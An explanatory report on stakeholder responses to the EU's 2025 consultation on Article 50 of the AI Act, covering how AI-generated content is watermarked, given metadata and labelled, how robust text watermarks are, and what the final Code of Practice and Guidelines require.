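# Responses to the EU's 2025 consultation on marking and labelling AI-generated content

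## What the Commission asked, and who answered

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Its transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, require the makers and professional users of certain AI systems to let people know when they are dealing with a machine or with something a machine has made. The article is short and leaves a good deal open, so in autumn 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked companies, public bodies, researchers and campaigners how it should work in practice. Their answers informed two documents published in summer 2026: a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) and the Commission's non-binding Guidelines on the whole of Article 50 (the Guidelines).

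### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a poster with it is a deployer. The Commission paraphrased the duties of both at the start of its questionnaire. *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems under Article 50* (2025), the response from the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces much of the questionnaire.

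Article 50(1) covers chatbots, voice assistants and other systems that interact directly with people. Providers must build them so that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. No notice is needed where, in the circumstances, this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs carry a machine-readable mark and that others can detect them as artificial. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the legal text, which requires solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Systems that only assist with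 standard editing, such as spelling checkers, are exempt, as are systems that do not substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning.

Article 50(3) requires deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to tell anyone exposed to such a system that it is operating. Emotion recognition software infers a person's mood from their face or voice, and biometric categorisation software sorts people into groups by bodily features.

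Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical, fictional or similar work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

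Marking and labelling are easy to confuse. In its *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems under Article 50* (2025), the German Bar Association asked the Commission whether an invisible watermark would satisfy Article 50(2) or whether the viewer had to see something like "Made with AI". From the wording, it seems clear enough that an invisible watermark would be enough, because the provider's mark is meant for software to detect. The label that people see or hear is the deployer's responsibility. The marking duty also covers much more content. A wallpaper pattern from an image generator, for example, needs a mark but no label.

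All four duties have an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent or investigate crime. The exception also covers systems authorised to prosecute crime, except under Article 50(3). It does not cover chatbots that the public can use to report a crime. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and distinguishable, reach people no later than when they first encounter the system or its output, and meet accessibility requirements for people with disabilities.

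### How a machine-readable mark works

A watermark is a signal that the provider embeds in the content itself. It is usually too faint for people to notice, but a detector can find it. The German Bar Association gave the example of Google's SynthID, which works in images, video and audio and needs its own detector.

Provenance metadata is attached to the file, rather than embedded in the picture or sound, and records how the content was made. In *Stakeholder Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems under Article 50*, Kwarkye, Kennedy and colleagues at the University of Galway's law school mention recording the model's name, the prompt or a simple flag that the work is synthetic. C2PA is both an industry coalition and its open standard for such metadata. Software that follows the standard adds a digital signature that makes later tampering with the record detectable.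 Users see the result under the name Content Credentials.

Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The provider computes a short code from each output and stores it, and anyone who later wants to check a file computes its code and looks for a match. With an ordinary cryptographic code, the smallest change to the file destroys the match, whereas "perceptual" codes tolerate some editing. Logging is a cruder method in which the provider keeps a record of what its system produced. The most technical dispute in the consultation was over how well any of these techniques hold up once content circulates online. The German Bar Association suggested taking a screenshot as a test, which gives an idea of how easy removal can be.

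### The questionnaire

The consultation opened on 4 September 2025. Its deadline was extended from 2 October to 9 October, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice* (2025). A parallel call, with the same extension, invited people and organisations to help draft the Code. The survey was in English only and had 24 questions in five sections, and respondents could skip questions that did not concern them. AFME, a European association of banks and other financial firms, answered only three questions, but its response, *Stakeholder Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems under Article 50* (2025), reproduces all 24.

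Not every answer could influence both documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, the Code's practical measures cover only Article 50(2) and (4), while the Guidelines cover the whole article and settle its scope, definitions and exceptions. Bontcheva and colleagues, who chaired the drafting of the Code, therefore did not address definitions or exceptions. Sorted by what each document covers, the questions divide roughly as follows.

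| Questions | Subject | Document the answers could shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Chatbots and other interactive systems | Guidelines only |
| 5–9 | Marking and detection | Guidelines on scope and exceptions (5); Code on techniques and standards (6–8); either (9) |
| 10–12 | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Guidelines only |
| 13–20 | Deepfakes and public-interest text | Guidelines on scope and exceptions (13–15, 17, 18); Code on ways of labelling (16, 19); either (20) |
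| 21–24 | Form of notices, overlap with other laws, advice for the Code | Guidelines (21–23); Code (24) |

Character limits shaped the answers. Most boxes allowed 500 characters, some allowed 400, and the box for advice on the Code allowed 750. AFME's replies are terse as a result. Homo Digitalis got around the limits by writing several hundred words on deepfakes and public-interest text in an overflow box under one question, then referring back to them in the small box under the next. The Commission mostly asked for examples and short justifications, and it received a great many examples but fewer developed arguments.

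In response to the questions on chatbots, Homo Digitalis listed six systems in use in Greece, including the government's myAIgov chatbot and a virtual assistant from the clothing chain Zara, and judged the AI interaction obvious in every case. For five of the six, its reason was that the system introduces itself as an AI, an assistant or a virtual guide. Article 50(1) requires that notice, so these examples do little to show when a provider could omit it. Only Alpha Bank's telephone line, which gives no notice, tests the exception for obvious AI interactions. The group thought callers would recognise an automated menu anyway. The German Bar Association rejected "Hello, I am Siri" as too unclear, even though many users know what Siri is. Kwarkye and colleagues raised the case of an elderly person who is careful but unfamiliar with AI, and who does not clearly fit the "reasonably well-informed"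 standard.

Respondents also wanted to know what counts as interacting with an AI system. The German Bar Association raised the case of a customer-service employee who sends a message partly written by AI. AFME asked about outputs that reach users who never requested them, and Kwarkye and colleagues asked about the algorithms that pick videos on TikTok. Respondents disagreed about how long a notice has to last. The software industry association BSA (2025) asked the Commission to confirm that a simple disclosure at the start is enough. Homo Digitalis preferred a small badge beside every answer, especially for minors and in long or emotional conversations.

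Respondents wrote less about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and what they wrote tended to support BSA's request for clearer definitions. The German Bar Association classed face recognition at borders as biometric categorisation, although such a system identifies a person and does not sort people into groups. If a committee of specialist lawyers can make this mistake, a shop owner using an AI camera probably will too. The association also asked what telling people about "the operation of the system" involves, since it could mean saying that AI is in use or explaining how the system works.

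### The submissions open to readers

Bontcheva and colleagues report 187 written submissions. The Commission told respondents that it might publish all contributions, and promised a summary based on aggregated data, with no direct quotations. Such a summary could show how opinion was distributed but not who argued what, which can be found only in the copies that respondents put online themselves.

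Besides the five bodies above, several groups of researchers and campaigners published their answers, in whole or in part. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, posted *AIAL's comments on AI Act Art.50 Transparency Consultation* (Pandit, Munarini and Birhane, 2025). BILETA, an association of law and technology academics, filed *BILETA Response to Stakeholder Consultation on the Transparency Requirements* (Blakely, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) in a university archive. The human rights organisation WITNESS described its recommendations in an article. The Integrity Institute, a membership body for people who work on the safety of online platforms, announced its answer in *Response to European Commission's Consultation on Transparency Requirements for Certain AI Systems* (2025), a notice that names the contributors but gives little of the content.

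| Respondent | Kind of body | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity Institute | Platform-safety professionals | 7 October 2025 | Notice of submission |
| AFME | Financial industry association | 8 October 2025 | Answers to questions 4, 9 and 20 |
| BSA | Software industry association | 8 October 2025 | Submission with web summary |
| Homo Digitalis | Digital rights group, Greece | 8 October 2025 | Completed survey form |
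| Pandit and colleagues | AI Accountability Lab, researchers | 9 October 2025 | Comments |
| German Bar Association | Professional body | October 2025 | Position paper following the survey |
| Blakely and colleagues | BILETA, academics | 2025 | Response as PDF |
| Kwarkye and colleagues | University of Galway, academics | Undated | Answers to the survey |
| WITNESS | Human rights organisation | Undated | Recommendations in an article |

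The table covers only nine of the 187 submissions and is hardly representative, because organisations that publish their lobbying tend to be associations, universities and campaign groups. It includes no answer from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral or Adobe, so it cannot show how the companies that must do most of the marking responded.

Microsoft's five-page paper, *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, partly fills the gap. It addresses the same issues in ten points, from the immaturity of text marking to the position of open-source developers. But Microsoft sent it to Germany's digital ministry on 20 October 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). It is best read as a position paper on the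 Guidelines and the Code, and may not match what Microsoft told the Commission. The news media are also missing from the table. Public and private broadcasters objected to the draft Guidelines' definition of a deepfake in June 2026, in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026).

### From the answers to the law

The drafters of the Code started work in November 2025 and published a first draft on 17 December, as the law firm Cooley reported in *EU AI Act* (2025). They published a second draft on 5 March 2026, and the Commission presented it as simpler and more flexible in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The final Code came out on 10 June, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, later confirmed it as an adequate means of demonstrating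 compliance. The Guidelines followed on 20 July. They are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 50. The article took effect on 2 August. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August, which applies only to the marking duty. The grace period is part of the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU's legislators had agreed but not yet formally adopted when the Commission wrote.

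Organisations can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 50 either way. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply. Non-signatories must prove to national authorities that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. Organisations may sign Section 1 (marking, for providers), Section 2 (labelling, for deployers) or both, but they cannot pick individual commitments.

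About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the list in European Commission (2026) had grown to 266, with 103 signing Section 1 and 219 signing Section 2. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic all signed Section 1. Adobe, one of the companies behind C2PA, is not on the list. The signatories of Section 2 are more varied and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

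Google signed the code of practice with reservations. Massin (2026), who heads the company's dealings with the EU institutions, set them out in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, posted on 24 July. Massin worried that more regulation could work against Europe's aims of competitiveness and simplification while the technology is still evolving, and warned that too many overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures would make it harder for people to get clear context. The worry about labels has more to do with the deployer's duty than with the invisible marks of Section 1. Google has a commercial stake in those marks, since the same post promotes SynthID and lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the partners helping to spread it.

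## Whether AI output can be marked reliably

Most of the dispute over marking concerns the phrase "as far as this is technically feasible", which qualifies the requirement in Article 50(2) that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Because of this phrase, claims about what is feasible are also claims about how much companies have to do. For example, if the available ways of marking text barely work, a provider can argue that the law requires little of it for text.

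### What the four criteria demand

The AI Act does not define "effective", "robust", "reliable" or "interoperable". *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) gives working definitions. Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, wrote the study under contract for the Commission, but the definitions have no official standing. A technique is effective if it can tell AI output from human work, robust if it is mature and the mark survives editing, and reliable if it performs consistently across different uses and is hard to forge. Techniques are interoperable if one method of detection works for every provider and every marking technique.

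Signed metadata does well on reliability because outsiders cannot easily forge a digital signature. It can also be interoperable if everyone's software follows the same standard. It is weak on robustness, because the record can be lost when someone re-saves the file or uploads it to a platform that discards metadata. Copying text out of a chat window also loses the record.

A watermark stays with the content when the file changes, but it does worse on the other criteria. Often only the provider's own detector can read it, so a person with a suspicious image has to guess which company's detector to try. In text, the signal weakens as people rewrite the words. A mark that survives some editing can also lead to false attribution, which Puccetti calls spoofing. A third party can change what a marked text means while the mark still points to the provider.

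This last problem comes from a trade-off as well as from the limits of current engineering. A mark that survives changes to the content will also survive some harmful ones, but one that breaks at the first change is easily lost. Any single technique is unlikely to avoid this trade-off, which is the best argument for combining several.

### The industry's case for flexibility

Microsoft argued that some marking techniques are much more mature than others. Its paper, *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, presents C2PA's Content Credentials as ready for audio-visual media and for text in "containerized" formats such as PDFs. Microsoft said marking for other text was still at an early stage and needed more research and standardisation before it would be reliable. It therefore wanted the Code to encourage mature, widely used techniques and otherwise let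 providers choose a method for each medium. BSA similarly asked for flexible, "channel-appropriate" methods and for recognition that both marking and detection have limits.

The distinction between media is sound, but the paper is inconsistent about audio. It first groups audio with text as a field still in active development, then lists it with images and video as having more mature and robust solutions. The paper's proposed test also favours C2PA, a coalition that Microsoft co-founded. The test has five principles for judging a technique: strong security, easy availability, interoperability across platforms, alignment with open metadata standards, and a way for producers and editors to communicate directly with consumers. None of them covers whether the mark remains after the file has circulated, which is the main weakness of metadata.

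### How other respondents graded the techniques

The questionnaire asked respondents to grade each technique against the legal criteria. Homo Digitalis skipped the questions on marking. Three other respondents gave grades, and the table shows their grades for robustness.

| Technique | German Bar Association | Kwarkye and colleagues | WITNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 4 out of 5 | Weak | Not graded separately |
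| Metadata | 4 out of 5 | Weak | 4 out of 5 (C2PA as a whole) |
| Cryptographic signature | Not graded | Strong | Graded as part of C2PA |
| Fingerprint | 3 out of 5 | Not graded | Graded as part of C2PA |
| Blockchain record | Not graded | Strong | Not graded |
| Software that detects AI content without a mark | 2 out of 5 | Not graded | Not graded |

The lawyers disagree about both main techniques, apparently because they understood "robust" differently. Kwarkye and colleagues at the University of Galway rated metadata weak because it is easy to remove, and signatures strong because they reveal tampering. But C2PA's signature is part of the metadata, so it can prove that a surviving record is genuine but is lost if the metadata is removed. Kwarkye and colleagues also thought highly of blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, though they conceded that it is expensive, fits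 poorly with other systems and produces records that ordinary users cannot read.

The German Bar Association rated watermarks and metadata highly for robustness, but its comments were more pessimistic. It described watermarking as potentially fragile, said that metadata can be stripped, and thought that marking text "remains challenging". The single rating for watermarks covers all media, so it does not show the difficulty with text. The association considered combinations of watermarks and metadata more robust, but said that they need cooperation along the whole chain from the generator to the platform. It also asked the Commission for examples of solutions that would satisfy the four criteria.

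Its most useful evidence was a German news report from July 2024, which said that Meta had dropped its automatic "Made with AI" label after the system reportedly applied it to genuine content too. Even a mark that survives intact can mislead people if the software that reads it infers too much from it.

BILETA's response, which Griffin (2025) submitted, was the most sceptical. It said that the technologies exist but that none can achieve the aims of Article 50, and asked why anyone would mandate something "functionally unproven". However, the legal text requires only what is feasible. The techniques BILETA listed, which it took from an Interpol report on synthetic media, are also a poor test of marking because most are forensic methods for examining content that may carry no mark. Later in the response, BILETA recommended that all synthetic content carry "watermarks or similar". It may have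 meant that an imperfect mark is better than none, but it did not say so.

### How much text a watermark needs

The strongest technical objection concerned short text. Microsoft said that the effectiveness of provenance and labelling tools "drops sharply" for outputs under 30 words, and wanted such outputs exempt. It gave no figures, but the claim can be checked against how text watermarks work.

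A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. In the best-known watermarking scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Red tokens remain possible, so the model can still write "the" where a sentence requires it, and readers do not notice the watermark. A detector with the key and the model's method of splitting text into tokens can reconstruct the division and count the green tokens.

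Human writing should contain about as many green as red tokens if the two parts are equal in size. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (hits − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

Here T is the number of tokens and "hits" is the number of green ones. The higher the z-score, the less likely chance is to explain the surplus. In Puccetti's example, a watermarked passage of 100 tokens has 72 green ones, for a z-score of 4.4, and an unmarked passage of 91 tokens has 51, for a score of 1.15. The detector reports a watermark only above a score of 4, so it classifies both correctly.

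The table below is an illustration using invented texts. It assumes that 70% of the tokens in marked text are green and that tokens are independent of each other. Forty tokens is roughly 30 English words, the limit Microsoft proposed.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens | z-score | Unmarked texts that score as high by chance | Marked texts that reach a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 2.5 | About 1 in 120 | About 1 in 18 |
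| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | About 1 in 25,000 | Just over half |
| 400 | 280 | 8.0 | Fewer than 1 in a trillion | Almost all |

Microsoft was therefore right about single 30-word messages. With a detection threshold of 2.5, the detector will wrongly flag about 8,000 of every million human-written messages. Raising the threshold to 4 will make it miss about 17 of every 18 marked messages.

The detection score grows with the square root of the text's length, so four times as much text doubles the score, and the arithmetic does not support a sharp limit at 30 words. A stronger watermark would also raise the score. If 90% of the tokens were green, a 40-token text would score about 5, though forcing the model's choices that hard could make the writing worse. Ten 40-token posts from one automated account also contain as much evidence as a single 400-token article, provided that the investigator knows they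 belong together.

Other schemes may need less text. Puccetti cites a 2023 study in which Kuditipudi and colleagues reliably detected marked text from as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced up to half of them. But their result depended heavily on how predictable the text was. Where only one continuation makes sense, as in a date, a quotation or a short factual answer, there is no real choice of words for the watermark to influence. Boilerplate may therefore be harder to mark than a poem, even when the boilerplate is longer.

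### What the Commission's study found

The Commission procured Puccetti's study and two others, one on audio and one on images and video, to inform the Code. It published all three in *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) on 8 May, a month before the final Code. Puccetti had finished the manuscript in January, after the first draft of the Code was published. Experts from industry and academia discussed the study's content at a workshop on 4 September 2025, the day the consultation opened, but most respondents had to answer without it.

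Puccetti compares five approaches: watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging, and software that tries to recognise AI text without a mark. Each comes close to meeting some of the criteria, but none meets them all. The robust techniques are open to spoofing, while those that resist forgery are easy to remove. Adding signed metadata to a watermark helps, but if the metadata is lost, the remaining watermark is as open to spoofing as before.

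The study adds accessibility as a fifth criterion, drawn from Article 50(5), and finds that every approach can meet it. None can be interoperable unless providers agree among themselves and with the regulators. This suggests that part of the feasibility problem is coordination, which the companies that say detection is not yet interoperable could partly fix.

Puccetti's overall verdict is less clear. Puccetti writes in the executive summary that further improvements in effectiveness, robustness and reliability would be desirable, but then concludes that current techniques are effective, robust and reliable, with a few weaknesses. The detailed findings fit the first, more cautious statement better, especially for short text, which Puccetti names as one of three main obstacles, alongside removal and spoofing.

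The recommendations vary with the use. General-purpose text generators could combine metadata and watermarks, and possibly add logging and detection software. A product-specific assistant could rely mainly on watermarks, while a system that drafts medical documents could use metadata. According to the study, marking text takes little computation compared with generating it and does not significantly lower the quality of the writing. This weakens any argument that marking text is too expensive.

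Practice has also changed since the consultation. Puccetti wrote that no major provider of text generators offered an easy way to check whether its model had written a passage. Google's SynthID came closest, but its detection service had a waiting list in August 2025. More recently, MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* described complaints about a watermark in text from Anthropic's model Claude. Some users worry that it can appear on writing they only asked Claude to edit, which then looks the same as text Claude wrote from scratch.

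CEPA, a policy think tank, makes the same point with the example of an analyst who is not a native English speaker. The analyst spends a week on the research and the argument, then asks an AI model to make the prose sound natural, and the model chooses every word. A watermark would correctly show that a machine produced the wording, but an employer might wrongly conclude that the analyst had not done the work. Better detection would not prevent this mistake, because the detection was already accurate.

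### Openly released systems

Marking is harder when a developer releases a system for others to download and run. Microsoft pointed out that software creates, signs and attaches a C2PA manifest, which records a file's origin, only after the system has generated the file. A company that hosts its own image generator can add a manifest to every picture, but it cannot do so when somebody else runs the generator. Microsoft concluded that the downstream user or host will often be better placed to add the manifest.

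Microsoft's second argument was that if a watermarking algorithm is public, attackers know how the mark works and can defeat it more easily. They may also find it easier to forge. Microsoft thought it better to avoid methods that are easy to attack, because they make all provenance information less trustworthy.

The first argument is convincing, but the second needs qualifying. A watermark can still work after its algorithm is published, because schemes like Kirchenbauer's rely on a secret key, and Google has published code that lets others build their own versions of SynthID for text. The difficulty is that an open release gives the marking step, and any key it needs, to people the developer does not control, and they can leave the step out. If the developer supplied no watermark, whoever runs the model can add one as it generates text, but nobody can add this kind of watermark to text that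 already exists.

Puccetti suggests structural marking for models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) are public, and opposes restricting open models as a way around the problem. The Code's approach is partly similar. According to the law firm PLMJ, it recommends incorporating the watermark into the model itself. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could then inherit the mark. But developers can ignore the recommendation, which would make marking harder for everyone who builds on their models.

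### WITNESS on privacy and durable marks

WITNESS worried more about what marks might reveal than about whether they work. In its survey answers, *Art. 50* (2025), it gave C2PA the top grade for effectiveness and high grades for everything else, but said that interoperability "may (or should) be limited" if privacy is not guaranteed. WITNESS has a stake in the standard because it has taken part in C2PA since 2020. Its concern about privacy comes from its work with journalists and human rights defenders, for whom a record of who made a video can be dangerous.

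WITNESS proposed that marks should record how people used AI and never who used it. Its *Navigating Human Rights in the EU AI Act* argues that nobody should have to give up personal information to establish whether content is artificial. Governments have already used fake news laws, surveillance requirements and data retention rules to suppress dissent, and WITNESS feared that provenance records would give them another tool.

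BILETA asked how a watermarking mandate could avoid being "surveillant". Part of the answer is that, to meet the law's requirement, a watermark needs to convey only whether a text is artificial, which identifies nobody. Some newer watermarks can hold longer messages, which could in principle include a user's identity. Puccetti regards such messages as going beyond what Article 50 requires. A provider that used them to identify users could not plausibly claim that the article required this.

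WITNESS also wanted marks to last. It uses the word "recipe" for information about what AI and editing each contributed to a piece of content, and wanted the recipe to stay attached through creation, editing, remixing and reuse. One of its examples came from the 2025 protests in Turkey, where a man appeared in a Pikachu costume. Someone turned the footage into AI-animated clips of the authorities chasing him. Marking the clips only as "AI" would be accurate, but viewers would not learn from the mark that the man and the protest were real.

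The two demands conflict. A yes-or-no watermark protects privacy but cannot carry a recipe. Metadata can carry a detailed one, but it is easily lost and may contain personal data. In its comments on the second draft of the Code, WITNESS (2026) proposed that signatories be free to delete personal information from a provenance record if the person concerned asks or the record does not need it, but required to keep the rest. This seems a sensible compromise, because a flat ban on removing provenance data would also stop signatories from removing the names and locations that WITNESS wanted to protect.

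WITNESS insisted that nobody should dismiss authentic material because it has no label or provenance record. A phone video of police violence may have no signed metadata because the phone does not support it, or because the person filming removed it for safety. If courts and newsrooms come to expect credentials, that video will lose credibility through no fault of its maker. The technical evidence supports WITNESS's position. Marks can disappear from AI output, and many genuine recordings never had any, so a missing mark is weak evidence of whether content is AI-generated.

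### What the Code requires

The European Commission's final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, summarises Measure 1.1, which covers marking techniques, as calling for digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging optional. The metadata must record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and include a time stamp where the system has the time available.

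Microsoft and BSA asked for a free choice of marking method and did not get it. The metadata layer should still suit Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC believes no other technology fits its description of that layer. Google was also well placed because it already had a watermark, SynthID.

WITNESS had backed layered marking when others called it infeasible, and WITNESS (2026) cited Adobe's Content Credentials, SynthID and OpenAI's use of C2PA as proof that it could be done. However, working products for images do not show that layered marking is feasible for short text, such as a two-sentence reply. WITNESS also fared well on privacy, since the Code, according to PLMJ, recommends adding further metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. Measure 1.2 deals with the non-removal of marks. WITNESS was less successful on transparency of provenance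 information, because that measure is optional.

The law firm Philip Lee lists text with audio, images and video among the outputs that signatories have to mark. This is difficult for a 30-word chatbot reply, because there is no file to hold the metadata and a watermark in so few words provides only weak evidence. Whether the duty covers such a reply is a question for the Guidelines.

Reliable detection requires cooperation that a marking rule alone cannot secure. WITNESS had asked for a broad range of organisations to have fair access to tools such as SynthID's detector, and the European Commission listed protocols for detection and verification among the main commitments of the second draft. Companies that make marking and detection tools may also sign Section 1. So many organisations have signed that section that a teacher or editor checking a doubtful paragraph could face dozens of separate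 detectors. As one scenario, Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would check a text for authentic metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating provider's detector. In a less demanding version, several trusted third parties would do this. Either arrangement would spare users from guessing which detector to try, but would also send any text without metadata to many companies.

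## Which outputs must be marked, and by whom

Article 50(2) applies to systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content". Read literally, this covers almost everything a generative system produces, even the word on a button. Microsoft, BSA and AFME asked the Commission to narrow this scope. BILETA instead called for marks on all synthetic content.

The European Commission settled most of these boundaries in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It relied heavily on the duty's purpose, which is to reduce deception by helping people tell AI content from other content. On 20 July it approved the content of the Guidelines, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were ready. The translations are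 now available, and the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes the Guidelines as adopted.

### Software code

Whether Article 50(2) covers code depends on the meaning of "text". In *Key recommendations for the forthcoming EC Guidelines on Article 50 AI Act*, Microsoft asked the Commission to confirm that the article does not cover code completion, which suggests code as a developer types. Microsoft argued that code instructs a computer and does not convey meaning to humans, and that using it poses no risk to trust in information.

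The first claim is overstated, since developers constantly read one another's code, and much of it contains comments in plain English. The second is more convincing, because code such as a sorting function is unlikely to mislead anyone about public affairs. BSA (2026), commenting on the second draft of the Code, added that developers reformat and restructure generated code, compile it into other languages and merge it with human work, which strips metadata and defeats watermarks.

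The first draft of the Code, published by an Italian banking-law site as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), left the question open in December 2025 and listed software code among the subjects on which the drafters wanted technical advice. The European Commission eventually excluded all source code, including configuration files and comments that form an integral part of it, which is more than Microsoft had asked for. Most code fits the Guidelines' definition of text as characters that humans can read and interpret, so the exclusion has to rest on the purpose of the law.

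The exclusion also covers markup languages, which are used to write web pages. It presumably does not cover the article a reader sees in the browser. Otherwise a provider could avoid marking a news story by generating it as a web page.

### Very short text

Microsoft asked to exempt outputs under 30 words while discussing changes that do not "substantially alter" the input. The request fits poorly there because a short text written from scratch may have no input to alter. It fits better with the words "technically feasible" and the law's reference to the "limitations of various types of content".

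The European Commission treated short text differently in the two final texts. In the Guidelines, it excluded short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words, interface labels and image captions. In the Code, it exempted "very short text" from watermarking but required a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, which is about 150 English words, or five times Microsoft's limit.

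The legal duty may still cover a 30-word chatbot reply, because it is longer than most of the examples in the Guidelines. But a signatory to the Code would apparently not have to watermark the reply, and free-form text cannot carry metadata, so the reply would be unmarked. The same 30 words exported as a PDF would need signed metadata.

Captions are the most doubtful item on the Commission's list. A false caption can turn a genuine photograph into misinformation, so excluding captions is easier to defend by feasibility than by the law's purpose.

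### Editing, translation and summaries

Article 50(2) exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not "substantially alter" the input or its semantics. Microsoft asked the Commission to define material and immaterial changes. Four trade associations (BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and ITI) argued in their *Joint Industry Statement* (July 2026) that translations and summaries should not automatically need marks, and asked for worked examples.

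The European Commission supplied the examples and accepted half of the argument:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translation and transcription | Summaries |
| Blurring faces, or deleting a background | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |

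Treating translations and summaries differently is defensible, because a translator is meant to keep the meaning while anyone who summarises has to decide what to leave out. But a translation still changes the words of the input, so the exemption for translation works only if preserving the meaning is enough. The exemption also assumes that the translation is accurate. If a machine mistranslates a minister's speech, it changes the meaning, and the provider will probably not know.

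The rules for pictures leave a similar gap. Deleting the background of a product photo is harmless, but deleting a background that contains a crowd of protesters changes what the picture shows. The Commission's general test is whether an edit affects "meaning, style or intent", which should catch the second case even though deleting backgrounds is on the exempt list.

Prose polished by AI is harder to classify. Under the general test, a change of style alone can take an edit beyond standard editing, but the example of rewriting refers to changes in "style, structure and meaning" together. In CEPA's example, an AI model reworded an analyst's prose, which could count as standard editing or go beyond it.

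If a system does both exempt and non-exempt work, the duty to mark depends on the individual output. A general chatbot would have to distinguish a request to fix the commas from a request to rewrite the argument. Many providers will probably find it simpler to watermark everything, in which case the exemption will do little for users who only want minor corrections.

### Synthetic voices for disabled people

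Microsoft asked for a general exemption for AI-assisted accessibility features. Some people with disabilities speak through augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tools, which can, for example, turn typed words into speech. Others use a customised neural voice, a synthetic voice made for a particular person. Microsoft argued that marking such speech in the same way as AI-written content would cause confusion and stigma, and might lead automatic filters to block it.

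This is Microsoft's strongest request. The speaker chooses the words and the system only delivers them, so the meaning of the input stays the same, as the exception requires. The European Commission agreed and named both technologies among its examples, but limited the exemption to content that "only transforms authentic human input". A communication aid that drafts whole replies for its user would probably not qualify.

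The Commission also requires a mark on realistic speech synthesised in a specific person's voice. Speech from the same voice-cloning software may therefore need a mark when it is made for an advertiser but be exempt when it is made for a patient who has lost the ability to talk. The Guidelines do not explain how the provider should tell the two uses apart.

### AI features inside ordinary software

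Microsoft asked whether an AI chart designer inside an otherwise conventional spreadsheet counts as an "AI system". The law does not exempt AI for being part of another product. Such an exemption would be easy to abuse, since a company could sell any text generator as part of a word processor.

The European Commission did not address the spreadsheet directly, but its rules on outputs exempt AI systems that only present or arrange existing content, and internal analytical tools that extract and structure data without summarising it. A chart drawn from the user's own figures should therefore be exempt. If the same feature adds a paragraph explaining the trend, that paragraph would count as a summary and need a mark, unless it is very short.

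### Business and internal use

BSA asked to exclude all business-to-business, internal and industrial uses. It argued that Article 50 protects people who know less than the company they are dealing with, whereas businesses are informed and have contracts and sector rules to protect them. It added that marking could expose trade secrets.

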